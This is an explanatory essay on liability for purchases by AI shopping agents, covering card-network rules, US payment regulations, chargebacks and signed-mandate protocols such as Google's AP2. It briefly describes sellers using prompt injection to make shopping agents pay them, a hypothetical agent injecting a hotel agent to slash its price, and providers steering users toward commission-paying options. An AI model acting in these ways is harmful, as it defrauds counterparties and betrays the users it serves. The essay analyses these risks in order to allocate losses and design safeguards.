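Lawyers differ somewhat on how settled this is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the division of risk between customers and banks as already clear enough. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* is more cautious, using the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. It concludes that the purchase may count as authorized, though no regulator has addressed the question directly. Both regulations refer to people, and a court could refuse to apply a comment about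 relatives to software. But that would help Ana only if the court also found that she hadn't made the payment herself.

A cardholder has a stronger case if the agent was hijacked. Some sellers in Magentic Marketplace used prompt injection to make shopping agents pay them. The comments to Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treat a transaction as unauthorized if someone obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud or robbery. A seller who takes control of an agent has arguably initiated the transaction through fraud. The matching comment to Regulation E, which covers debit cards, mentions only someone who obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, and a seller can hijack an agent without seeing the card. A debit cardholder would have to rely on the general definition of an unauthorized transfer, so the payment may be easier to reverse on a credit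 card.

### Visa's rules for agents

Visa has had express rules on agent purchases since April 2026. The current ones are in section 4.1.23 of its Core Rules, in the edition of October 24, 2026, which Chargeflow summarizes. Before an agent stores a card or acts on instructions, its provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check her identity, and the instructions must have an expiry date. The agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set, and it must pay with a token that stands in for the card number. Repeat orders need consent too. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed. (For Ana's January booking, that period would end in May, just as her trip fell through.)

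TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes Visa's Rule 4.1.23.10, which makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If an agent oversteps the purchase criteria, its provider has broken Visa's rules, and Visa can remove the provider from the program. But the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase, and the section sets out no separate procedure for disputing it.

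However, the rule is less harsh than it looks. Visa describes its rulebook as governing the financial institutions that take part in its system, so the rule can't cancel rights that Regulation Z gives to consumers. And if Visa treats Ana as having booked the room herself, she should have the same grounds for dispute as anyone who did. Someone who reads "flexible" on a hotel's website and then can't cancel may dispute the charge, and the rule doesn't change that.

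Mastercard doesn't seem to have published an equivalent. FBT Gibbons found its public Transaction Processing Rules silent on agents in 2026, and Chargeflow's guide still described them that way in November. Mastercard handles agents through programs such as Agent Pay, which issues card tokens tied to a registered agent. (American Express has promised to cover some mistakes by registered agents, an offer that the next section examines.)

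### Ana's two possible claims

Suppose Ana tells her issuer that she never authorized the payment, and the issuer files it as fraud. This claim should fail on the merits, because she gave a genuine agent access to her card and is responsible on Visa's network for what a registered provider does.

A bad fraud claim might still succeed. A merchant usually answers a fraud claim with evidence such as the buyer's device, internet address and browsing history, but on an agent's order these may belong to the agent's platform or not exist. A merchant can also avoid fraud losses through 3-D Secure, a check in which the issuer confirms the buyer's identity, sometimes with a code or fingerprint. If the check succeeds, the issuer normally bears the loss from fraud. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent on a data-center computer tends to trigger the demand for a code, which it can't receive. On bookings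 made through a card network's agent program, the issuer typically carries the fraud risk because the payments are authenticated and tokenized. Who bears the loss from a bad fraud claim may therefore depend on the checkout technology rather than on who misled whom.

Ana's better claim is that the booking was not as described. She would send the issuer the message in which the hotel's agent called the rate flexible, with proof that she cancelled and asked for a refund. She could also use Visa's code for cancelled services, 13.7, which applies when a merchant refuses a refund without having properly disclosed its limits on cancellation. Under Regulation Z, she would argue that the hotel didn't provide the service as agreed. It helps that she never stayed there, since the regulation doesn't cover complaints about the quality of something the buyer has accepted.

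The hotel would again point to the linked terms. It is unclear whether giving an agent a link counts as disclosure to its principal, and neither network seems to have published an answer. Blaming its own software would be a weaker defense. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has said that businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). His remark isn't a chargeback rule, but it matches the reasoning in *Moffatt*.

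Now suppose the hotel's agent had written "non-refundable" and Ana's agent had booked the room anyway. A fraud claim would fail because her agent had access to her card, and a misdescription claim would fail because the hotel described the room accurately. Goodwin gives a similar example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveler can't realistically use the ticket, even though the airline has done nothing wrong.

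Issuers will also struggle to tell these cases apart. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a November banking conference discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. TinyFish found no reason code for agents in either network's public guides, and no field in the dispute file for the agent's mandate. Signed mandates might show what the shopper authorized, if issuers learn to read them.

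Even a successful claim would return only the $840 and any related card charges, not the extra cost of a replacement room.

### Businesses and sellers

A company that buys through an agent has weaker protection than Ana. Regulation Z mostly covers consumer credit, so a firm can't rely on the regulation's billing-error procedure. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* explains that the limit on liability for unauthorized use also applies to business cards. But if an issuer supplies ten or more cards for a firm's employees, the issuer and the firm can agree on other terms.

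Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs wire transfers and other commercial payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, Goodwin explains, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. An agent with valid credentials would pass most such procedures. A firm that lets its agent pay by card can at least ask its issuer to file a chargeback under one of the network's reason codes.

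Sellers harmed by a buyer's agent have no equivalent to the chargeback. Suppose Ana's agent used prompt injection to make the hotel's agent lower its price from $840 to $84. Chargebacks only take money from merchants, so the hotel couldn't collect the missing $756 from Ana's card. It would have to refuse the booking or take her to court.

### Volumes, costs and false claims

Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Visa (2026). The number of payments on its network grew by more than 80% over roughly the same period, so a smaller share of payments is now disputed. Mastercard and the research firm Datos Insights forecast that chargebacks will cost $36.9 billion worldwide in 2026 and $46.1 billion in 2029, as Chargeflow reports. Both networks sell tools for handling disputes, so they have some interest in reporting large numbers. None of these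 figures separates agent purchases from other purchases.

Some of these disputes are what the industry calls friendly fraud, in which a buyer receives what she ordered but tells her bank that she never ordered it. It's hard to know how common this is, partly because many estimates come from companies that sell protection against it. Visa lets merchants answer such claims with Compelling Evidence 3.0, a record of earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card with matching details, such as the device or internet address. Agents weaken this defense because thousands of unrelated shoppers may share one platform's addresses.

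Cardholders' honest mistakes are also harder to tell from lies when an agent does the buying. A cardholder may fail to recognize something her agent bought two weeks ago and report it as fraud in good faith. Goodwin expects trouble from buyers who dislike what the agent chose, since they have a reason to present their regret as a failure of delivery. Ana's issuer would receive much the same complaint from her as from someone who asked for the cheapest room, got it, and changed her mind.

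Merchants object that they pay for the mistakes of software they didn't choose and can't inspect. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, as Chargeflow describes them, leave refunds and chargebacks to others unless the law requires OpenAI to pay. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift some of the risk to an agent's platform by contract, but smaller ones rarely have the bargaining power. A New York enforcement attorney on the November panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Without such a rule, merchants may block agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to do so when they can't prove that a payment was authorized.

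The usual reply is that chargebacks make sellers careful. This has some force in Ana's case, because the hotel could easily have avoided the dispute by having its agent write "non-refundable" in every such offer. The networks also monitor merchants with many disputes, who risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards. In the United States and several other regions, Visa's standard trigger is at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and a ratio of 1.5% between that total and the merchant's online sales. Mastercard's program starts at 100 chargebacks a month and a ratio of 1.5%.

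These thresholds would do little about a single hotel. If it sold 1,000 "flexible" rooms in a month and 25 guests disputed the charge, its dispute ratio would be 2.5%, but 25 disputes are far too few for either program. A large booking site would be more likely to reach the thresholds, though agents alone won't push many careful merchants over them soon. Chargeflow illustrates the risk with invented dispute rates of 0.6% for ordinary orders and 6% for agent orders. At those rates, a merchant's overall rate would reach 1.5% only once agents placed about a sixth of its orders, far more than is typical today.

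The argument about care also applies only to mistakes that a seller can prevent. If the hotel's agent writes "non-refundable" and Ana's agent books the room anyway, the hotel can do little else besides turning agents away. Making the hotel pay would return Ana's money, but it would put no direct pressure on the company that could fix her agent, because the card networks' rules never charge the agent provider for a chargeback.

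## Who should bear the loss when nobody committed fraud?

Suppose again that the hotel's agent clearly wrote "non-refundable" and Ana's agent booked the room anyway. The law firm FBT Gibbons calls a purchase like this misauthorized. It falls between an unauthorized purchase and a plainly authorized one. In an unauthorized purchase, someone spends money the principal never delegated to anyone. In a plainly authorized one, the agent followed clear instructions and the principal merely regrets the result.

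FBT Gibbons expects many of these disputes to be mundane. For example, a household agent might reorder groceries from the wrong store at a much higher price, or a shopping assistant might accept a recurring delivery that its user never agreed to. The parties will often disagree about whether the software made a mistake or the buyer simply regrets the purchase.

### Four plausible accounts

Ana can point out that she asked for a refundable room. The hotel can answer that it received an order through a normal channel with a valid card, held the room, and could not have known what Ana had told her agent. The payment firm checked a genuine credential and moved the money as instructed. Ana's agent provider can reply that she connected her card, set a cap of $900 and let the agent book without asking her.

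All four accounts can be true at once. FBT Gibbons predicts that in practice the loss will depend on who designed the agent's permissions, who kept the best records, and whether each party had good reason to rely on the others. An issuer also has to file the dispute under an existing category, which may decide the result before anyone considers who was at fault. This is quite believable as a forecast, but it would make a poor rule because the company with the best records isn't necessarily the one that could have prevented the mistake.

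Product design already determines who bears some of these losses. A provider that lets its agent make purchases below a certain price without asking the user has in effect decided that users will bear the losses from small mistakes, unless it also promises refunds.

### The cheapest precaution

Wagman would decide in advance who bears the loss, for example by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers call that party the cheapest cost avoider, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A party that has to pay for its mistakes will take precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent. Assigning the loss to the party with the cheapest effective precaution should therefore keep the combined cost of mistakes and precautions low.

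In Ana's original case, where the hotel's agent called the rate flexible, every party could have done something to prevent the loss. Suppose one in 100 agent bookings ends like hers, with a loss of $840. If nobody does anything to prevent these losses, they average $8.40 per booking. The figures in this table are invented.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per booking | Mistakes prevented | Remaining loss per booking | Total |
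|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $0 | 0% | $8.40 | $8.40 |
| Hotel | Its agent copies the recorded cancellation terms into every offer | $0.05 | 80% | $1.68 | $1.73 |
| Agent provider | The agent compares those terms with the mandate before paying | $0.10 | 90% | $0.84 | $0.94 |
| Ana | She reads the terms herself | $2.00 | 70% | $2.52 | $4.52 |
| Payment firm | It obtains the mandate and the terms and compares them | $1.50 | 60% | $3.36 | $4.86 |

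On these numbers, the agent provider should bear the loss because its check catches more mistakes, even though the hotel's precaution costs half as much. Ana's precaution is expensive mainly because it takes her time, and if she took it on every booking, she would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. The payment firm would have to collect documents that it doesn't normally see. Real costs could easily differ enough that the hotel should bear the loss instead.

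Who should bear the loss also depends on the mistake. If the hotel's agent writes "non-refundable", the hotel has already taken its precaution, and the provider is the obvious party to bear the loss. If Ana asks only for "somewhere nice" and dislikes the room, she could have avoided the problem by adding a few words to her request.

If the hotel and the provider both checked for mistakes, and their checks failed independently, only 2% of the mistakes would get past both. The total would fall to about $0.32 per booking. But if only the provider pays for these mistakes, the hotel has no reason to spend its five cents. The law could let the provider recover money from a hotel whose agent misdescribed the room, or it could divide the loss between them.

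### Chip cards and bank transfers

The card industry has moved losses in this way before. Until October 2015, US issuers generally bore the loss when somebody paid in a shop with a counterfeit card. Chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, but they help only if the card has one and the shop's terminal can read it. So the networks began charging counterfeit losses to whichever side hadn't upgraded. A merchant that swiped a chip card through an old terminal now bore the loss through its acquirer. The issuer still bore it if the card had no chip or if both sides had upgraded.

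Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at US merchants with chip terminals fell by 76% between December 2015 and December 2018. Wagman cites the liability shift as a precedent for agents. But the chip rule is easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a terminal reads chips, while people can disagree about whether an agent read an offer carefully enough. A network could get closer to the chip rule by defining the precautions narrowly. For example, a hotel would bear the loss if it didn't supply its cancellation terms in a standard format, and the agent's provider would bear it if the hotel supplied them and the agent ignored them.

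Making a party bear a loss for not taking a precaution achieves little if that party can't yet take it, so the timing would need care. Some US merchants sued the card networks because the losses moved to them while the chip terminals they had bought were still awaiting certification.

Since October 7, 2024, a customer in the United Kingdom who is tricked by a fraudster into making a bank transfer can normally get up to £85,000 back per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. Both firms can help prevent such fraud, because the sending firm can warn its customer or delay a suspicious payment, and the receiving firm can refuse accounts to fraudsters. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 from the refund and can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to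 protect themselves.

Between October 2024 and mid-2025, firms returned close to 90% of the money lost in claims that the scheme covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023, when reimbursement was mostly voluntary, victims got back roughly two-thirds, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same payments.

Ana couldn't use this scheme, because she paid by card and the UK rules exclude ordinary disputes with genuine sellers such as the hotel. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability for agent purchases in the UK as unresolved. But an even split would suit her case fairly well. With the invented figures, the hotel and the agent provider would each face a loss of $4.20 a booking if neither acted. Once the provider had added its check, the hotel could still save about 34 cents a booking by spending five cents.

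### What agent users get today

Several large US banks are putting these losses on their customers. In November 2026 Citibank changed its online terms so that anything an outside company's agent does with a customer's account counts as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had also revised their terms, and Wells Fargo's changes were due on November 24. The banks want customers to stop giving agents their financial details (Collins, 2026, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*).

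Citi also doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America plans to keep its own limits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. The banks have also warned regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would be good for customers but expensive for banks.

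FBT Gibbons notes that banks can't use their contracts to avoid Regulation E, Regulation Z or the card networks' rules. A customer whose hacked agent empties her account may therefore have a claim regardless of her bank's terms. In December California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting agent losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

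Holding customers responsible for handing over a password makes some sense, because they can choose not to. They can do much less about an agent that misreads a hotel's terms. Visa's rule on registered agents has the same weakness, because it treats the cardholder as having made the purchase even when the agent made the mistake.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), the wallet leaves refunds to merchants and disputes to card issuers, and it accepts credit cards but not debit cards. That restriction helps users a little, because credit cardholders have stronger rights to dispute a charge than debit cardholders.

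Before each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The approval also creates a record of what the user authorized, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). This step should stop some mistakes, but it would make others harder to dispute. If Ana had approved "hotel, $840" without noticing that the refund condition was missing, the record would support the hotel. OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases in advance within a spending limit. The record would then show what Ana had told her agent to buy, which might help her if it included the refund condition.

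American Express has promised the most. On April 14, 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, under which it would protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. An eligible error includes a purchase that departs from what the customer authorized. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main conditions:

- The customer must use a US credit card that American Express issued.
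- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- American Express must have received the customer's authenticated purchase intent, which is a confirmed statement of what she wanted.
- The customer must first start a return with the merchant, where that is possible.

Claims under American Express's terms may fail if the instruction was subjective. The company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can change the terms at any time.

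Ana's instruction would fit these conditions well, because anyone can check whether a room is refundable and costs no more than $900. She would ask the hotel for her money and, if it refused, claim the $840 from American Express without having to show that the hotel had misled her. The protection also covers "other reasonable charges" that result directly from the error. If her agent had booked the wrong night and she had needed to pay more for a last-minute room, the protection might cover the difference, which a chargeback would not.

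The protection doesn't seem to be available yet, however. In May 2026 American Express still described it as a future feature and hadn't finished the specifications for registering agents. In November ChatGPT Wallet became the first product to use the developer kit, but OpenAI mentioned only existing card protections, such as those for defective items. American Express doesn't appear to have announced since then that customers can claim for an agent's error.

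American Express's published terms also leave open who would finally pay. The company might absorb the cost to attract customers, or it might recover the money from agent providers. Recovering it would put more pressure on the providers, who can fix the agents, though the threat of losing registration might be enough to make the worst of them act.

### Should agent providers pay?

For mistakes like Ana's, the cheapest-cost argument supports the New York enforcement attorney's view, reported by PYMNTS, that AI providers should pay. Her provider can test its agent on thousands of bookings and fix a fault once for all its users, while Ana can't inspect the software and may use it for only a few trips a year. A provider that paid for these mistakes would also have a reason to count them, which matters because customers never notice many of them.

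Existing law gives her only an uncertain route to compensation. PYMNTS points to a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday itself could be liable. But the applicants were not parties to Workday's contracts with employers, so the case more closely resembles the hotel suing Ana's provider. PYMNTS also mentions claims for defective design or missing safeguards, but US courts usually reserve product liability for injuries and damaged property, and Ana has lost only money.

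A provider could be responsible for the conditions in a mandate that anyone can check, despite the common objection that users give vague instructions. Someone who asks for "the best refundable room under $900" has set two such conditions, and the provider could be responsible for those while she bears the risk on "best". A provider can hardly guarantee that a hotel is "really nice", and American Express is probably right to exclude arguments about taste, but excluding every mandate that contains a vague word would go too far. Agents can also check with the user before acting, and Wagman suggests that a mandate should include instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

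Another worry is that users will stop taking care once somebody else pays. British banks raised a similar objection to reimbursing scam victims, but early figures don't show a surge in carelessness. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted fewer transfer-scam cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, though the total lost rose. This is weak evidence about how people would use agents, because being scammed is frightening, while a wrong hotel booking is mostly a nuisance. A small deduction from each reimbursement, like the British £100, would give users some reason to write clear instructions, but it would also eliminate most claims over groceries.

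Providers would pass at least part of the cost on to users. In the invented example, a provider that added the check and paid for the remaining mistakes would spend 94 cents per booking, or about 0.1% of the price of Ana's room. Careful users would partly subsidize careless ones. But users already bear these losses, and an occasional bill for $840 is harder to manage than about a dollar on every booking.

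Small developers have a stronger complaint. Suppose the provider's check costs $400,000 to build and two cents per booking to run. Across five million bookings, that averages ten cents each, the figure in the table. Across 10,000 bookings, it averages $40.02 each, far more than the $7.56 it would save. A small developer would have to buy the check from a larger company, take out insurance or leave the market. A cap on liability could keep some small developers in business, but it would leave some customers uncompensated. Someone who runs a free model on her own computer is her own agent provider, so she has no one else to charge for the loss.

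None of these objections seems strong enough to justify leaving the whole loss with Ana. A sensible rule might require her provider to refund purchases that break a condition anyone can check, and let the provider recover the money from a merchant whose agent misdescribed the product. The rule would depend heavily on proof of what Ana asked for and what the hotel offered.

Wagman doubts that the industry will write such a rule, since each company would rather the loss fell on another. The chip shift suggests that this is a little too pessimistic. The card networks were able to impose that rule on issuers and merchants because both needed access to the networks. Agent providers increasingly need it too, so Visa or American Express could require them to accept responsibility for agent errors when they register. The networks may hesitate while they are competing to attract those providers.

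### When merchants pay the agent provider

Making providers liable could give shoppers more reason to doubt that agents are on their side. A provider that offers its agent for free would need money to cover a growing refund bill, and merchants are an obvious source. According to Wagman, OpenAI isn't taking a cut of ChatGPT Wallet transactions at launch, but that could change. Shoppers may already be suspicious. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) suggests that a group of global banks, which published principles for agent shopping in September, thinks they are. The banks have their own reasons to encourage that doubt, since agents could threaten their deposits.

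Suppose two refundable rooms suit Ana equally well. One costs $790 and earns her provider no commission, while the other costs $840 and earns it a 10% commission, or $84. Steering her to the second room costs her an extra $50. Both rooms satisfy her mandate, so a rule that made providers pay for misauthorized purchases wouldn't apply.

Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty for this, modeled on the rules that require financial brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts and act in the customer's interest. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require disclosure, which might help Ana if it included the price of the cheaper room. She would learn very little from a bare notice that the provider "may receive a commission," and would probably start to ignore it.

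Under the law on human agents, an agent who secretly takes a commission from the other side generally has to hand it over to the principal, even if the principal can't show a loss. Under the same rule, Ana's provider would have to pay her the $84, and she wouldn't have to prove that a loyal agent would have found the cheaper room. Courts would first have to accept that the provider, as a company acting for her, owes her the same duty as a human agent, which its terms of use may well deny. She would also have to learn about the commission, so regulators would probably need the power to inspect payments between merchants and providers.

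## How can anyone prove what an agent was told to do?

A rule requiring Ana's provider to refund any purchase that broke a checkable condition would work only if someone could check the condition. Ana remembers asking for a refundable room. Whoever decides her dispute will want better evidence than her memory, and the companies she is complaining about hold most of it.

People who make a deal usually leave messages and signed copies behind, and one of them can say later what they understood. When agents deal with each other, the record may be "partial, inconsistent between the parties, or absent altogether", warns the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. (The association is a non-profit that runs private arbitrations.)

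FBT Gibbons expects five facts to decide most disputes over agent purchases. The last column of this table is partly guesswork.

| Fact | In Ana's case | Who holds the record | Why the holder may not want to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Whether she asked for a refundable room | Her agent provider; she may have a chat history | It may prove that the agent made a mistake |
| The permissions in force when the agent acted | Her $900 cap, and whether the agent could book without asking | Her agent provider | It may show that the default settings were too loose |
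| The agent's steps | Whether it opened the cancellation terms before paying | Her agent provider | It reveals how the product works, and perhaps a fault that affects other users |
| The terms shown to the agent | The word "flexible" and the linked terms | The hotel, and probably her agent provider | Other guests may have received the same message |
| The payment authorization | $840, the card, the time | The issuer, the card network and the hotel's payment processor | It contains card data and fraud signals |

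The payment record is often the most complete of the five, but it helps Ana least, because nobody disputes that she paid $840. The records of the permissions and the terms have to date from the booking, because her current settings and the hotel's current website prove little about what her agent could do or what it was shown in January.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Several companies want to prove what an agent was told to do with digitally signed mandates. A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one character of the file changes afterward, the check fails.

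Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 describes two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. It goes to whoever supplies the card details (such as a digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

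Both types can be open or closed. If Ana is there to approve the finished booking, she signs closed mandates for that exact purchase. If she wants her agent to buy while she is away, she signs open mandates containing her conditions. The agent then chooses a room and signs closed mandates with its own key. It must present the open and closed mandates together so that the hotel can compare the booking with Ana's conditions.

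The hotel also signs records, starting with the checkout, a file that lists the items and the price before anyone pays. Afterward it signs a receipt for the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor signs one for the Payment Mandate. Hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file does, link these files so that nobody can attach Ana's payment to a different booking without the change being detectable.

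Ana approves the mandate on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a possible attacker. But the agent still drafts the mandate she sees there. If the draft omits the refund condition and Ana doesn't notice, her approval will produce a valid signature on the wrong instructions. The standard fields in version 0.2 also have no place for her original words, so the mandate preserves only the agent's paraphrase.

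The signature may not be Ana's. AP2 lets her sign with a credential from an outside issuer, but it also lets her agent provider sign with its own key after she approves on the provider's screen. The provider's signature may be enough in a dispute with the hotel, but if Ana accuses the provider, the main proof of what she approved would come from the provider itself.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, someone examining a dispute checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and confirms that the mandates, receipts and checkout belong together. The files can then serve as evidence of what Ana and the companies saw. The specification does not cover how an arbiter should use them, how long anyone must keep them or how to obtain them. The documentation suggests that a card network could compare the signed mandate with the details of a dispute to help decide who is accountable, but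 AP2 has no rule on who pays.

This leaves Ana's issuer with the less useful half of the record, the Payment Mandate, which payment firms can supply. A refund condition would be in the Checkout Mandate, and AP2 lists only the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources for it. Those are also the two parties whose mistakes are in question. The specification notes that an automated way to request the Checkout Mandate would be valuable but doesn't define one.

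### A mandate for Ana's booking

Suppose Ana lets her agent book while she is away. Her open mandates might contain these conditions:

| Mandate | Condition | Ana's value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Four hotels | The hotel |
| Checkout | Line items | One room from a list of acceptable rooms | The hotel |
| Checkout | **Refundable** | **Full refund if she cancels by June 1** | **The hotel** |
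| Payment | Amount range | At most $900 | The wallet and the hotel's payment processor |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The same four hotels | The wallet and the hotel's payment processor |
| Payment | Reference | A hash of the open Checkout Mandate | The wallet and the hotel's payment processor |

The refund condition, in bold, would decide the case, but it is the only one in the table that AP2 doesn't define. Version 0.2 has standard conditions for merchants, items, payees, means of payment, amounts, budgets, repeat purchases and dates, but not for refunds. A sample mandate from an earlier version had a field named "required_refundability" and another for the shopper's own words, which were a request for "cool red shoes in my size".

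A company can add a condition by giving it a unique name, a format and a procedure for checking it. For Ana's condition, the hotel's software could compare her June 1 date with the cancellation deadline in the checkout. AP2 doesn't prescribe what a checkout contains, although its sample includes a return policy of "30-day returns". *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a signed offer that includes a refund window and a pointer to the seller's refund rules. Adding such fields doesn't look technically hard, but getting thousands of hotels to fill them in consistently will be harder.

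If the hotel's software doesn't recognize Ana's condition, AP2 requires it to treat the condition as failed. The booking would then stop, or the hotel could ask Ana to approve it herself. This is a sensible safeguard, but it would interrupt a lot of bookings until most hotels supported the condition, so agent providers would be tempted to leave the condition out.

With the condition in place, the signed files would settle several versions of Ana's dispute. If the checkout promises free cancellation until June 1, the hotel owes her a refund. If the checkout is marked non-refundable, her agent submitted a booking that broke her mandate, and the hotel accepted an order it should have rejected. The hotel also couldn't claim it didn't know her limit, which would help her if a court applied the agency rule about known limits, or in a country that had adopted UNCITRAL's model law.

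But suppose the checkout doesn't mention cancellation, and the only evidence is the message in which the hotel's agent called the rate flexible. The mandate would prove what Ana wanted, and the hotel should not have let the booking through. But proving that the hotel misled her would still require the message, and AP2 doesn't record what agents tell each other before the checkout.

Splitting the mandate in two also helps Ana tell the hotel about her refund condition without revealing her $900 cap. Under AP2, the refund condition would go to the hotel and the cap to the payment firms, although a hotel that processes its own payments would see both.

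### Records from Mastercard, EMVCo and arbitrators

Mastercard released Verifiable Intent in March 2026. It links the cardholder's authorization, her instructions to the agent and the purchase that follows (Subscription Insider, *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, 2026). It is meant to work with AP2 and with other companies' agents, wallets and payment networks (The Paypers, *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*). When the shopper is absent, it should give the merchant enough information to judge whether to ask for confirmation. The specification is a draft, version 0.1 (Mastercard, *Verifiable Intent*).

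Verifiable Intent appears to supply evidence without assigning liability. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all launched frameworks for agent purchases. But Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at the payment company Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it remains largely undecided who bears the loss in a dispute.

A signed mandate works well for one purchase but less well for an instruction that lasts for months. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. If its first three purchases stay within the budget and the fourth goes over, the card is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong, so somebody has to keep a running total to catch the overspending.

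On September 1, 2026, EMVCo, a technical body that six card networks own jointly, published a draft framework for a shared record of shoppers' instructions (EMVCo, 2026). Through its "Intent Services", merchants, issuers and others could register and look up these instructions before, during and after a purchase. If Ana changed her instructions in February, such a record could show which version applied to a January booking.

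EMVCo didn't mention liability in its announcement. The draft was open for comment until September 30, and nobody has to adopt it. It could still matter a great deal later, because once a shared record exists, the card networks could add separate rules on who pays, as they did with chip cards.

The American Arbitration Association focuses on the terms of the deal. It launched the Legal Context Protocol with Integra Ledger and other companies in June 2026, according to its *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A seller posts a small file at a standard web address, where a buyer's agent can find the terms. In a preview of the protocol, a fuller version of the file includes a hash of the exact document, a dispute clause and an address for handling returns, and it requires the buyer's side to sign before buying. The protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar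 purchases until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

The simplest version offers Ana much less. The file contains only a link to the terms, and an agent consents to them by going ahead with the purchase. Without a hash, Ana would struggle to show that the hotel had changed the terms since January. This version could even hurt her, because the hotel could argue that its cancellation terms were where her agent should have looked.

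The Legal Context Protocol doesn't seem to assign liability, but the terms it preserves may do so. PYMNTS notes that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. A hotel could put a clause to that effect in its terms, and the protocol would make the clause easier to prove. The seller also picks the dispute clause. The association has a commercial interest in arbitration clauses because it charges fees to administer the cases.

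### What a signature leaves open

A valid mandate shows what somebody approved, but not whether the agent understood the request or acted in its principal's interest. If Ana's agent overpays for a refundable room but stays under her cap, the booking passes every check in her mandate. AP2 acknowledges that an agent may choose badly and relies on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage.

Many wishes also don't fit into a field. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but it can't check "close" until someone, normally the agent, turns it into a list of seats or a distance in meters. If the agent decides that row 40 is close and the user approves the list without studying the seating plan, the signed record will support the agent. A provider could reduce this problem by storing the original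 request with the conditions, so that an arbiter could see where the translation went wrong.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues also found that some AP2 implementations accept mandates outside the context in which the user approved them. In principle, permission for one booking might then be used to pay for another. Version 0.2 of AP2 has several rules against reuse. For example, an agent may not submit a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. These rules depend on companies implementing them properly, and AP2 allows payment firms to refuse overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to.

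### The agent's own account

These records don't seem to capture how an agent reached its choice. FBT Gibbons thinks the ability to reconstruct an agent's reasoning will decide disputes over whether it went beyond its instructions. That view probably relies too much on the reasons a model gives.

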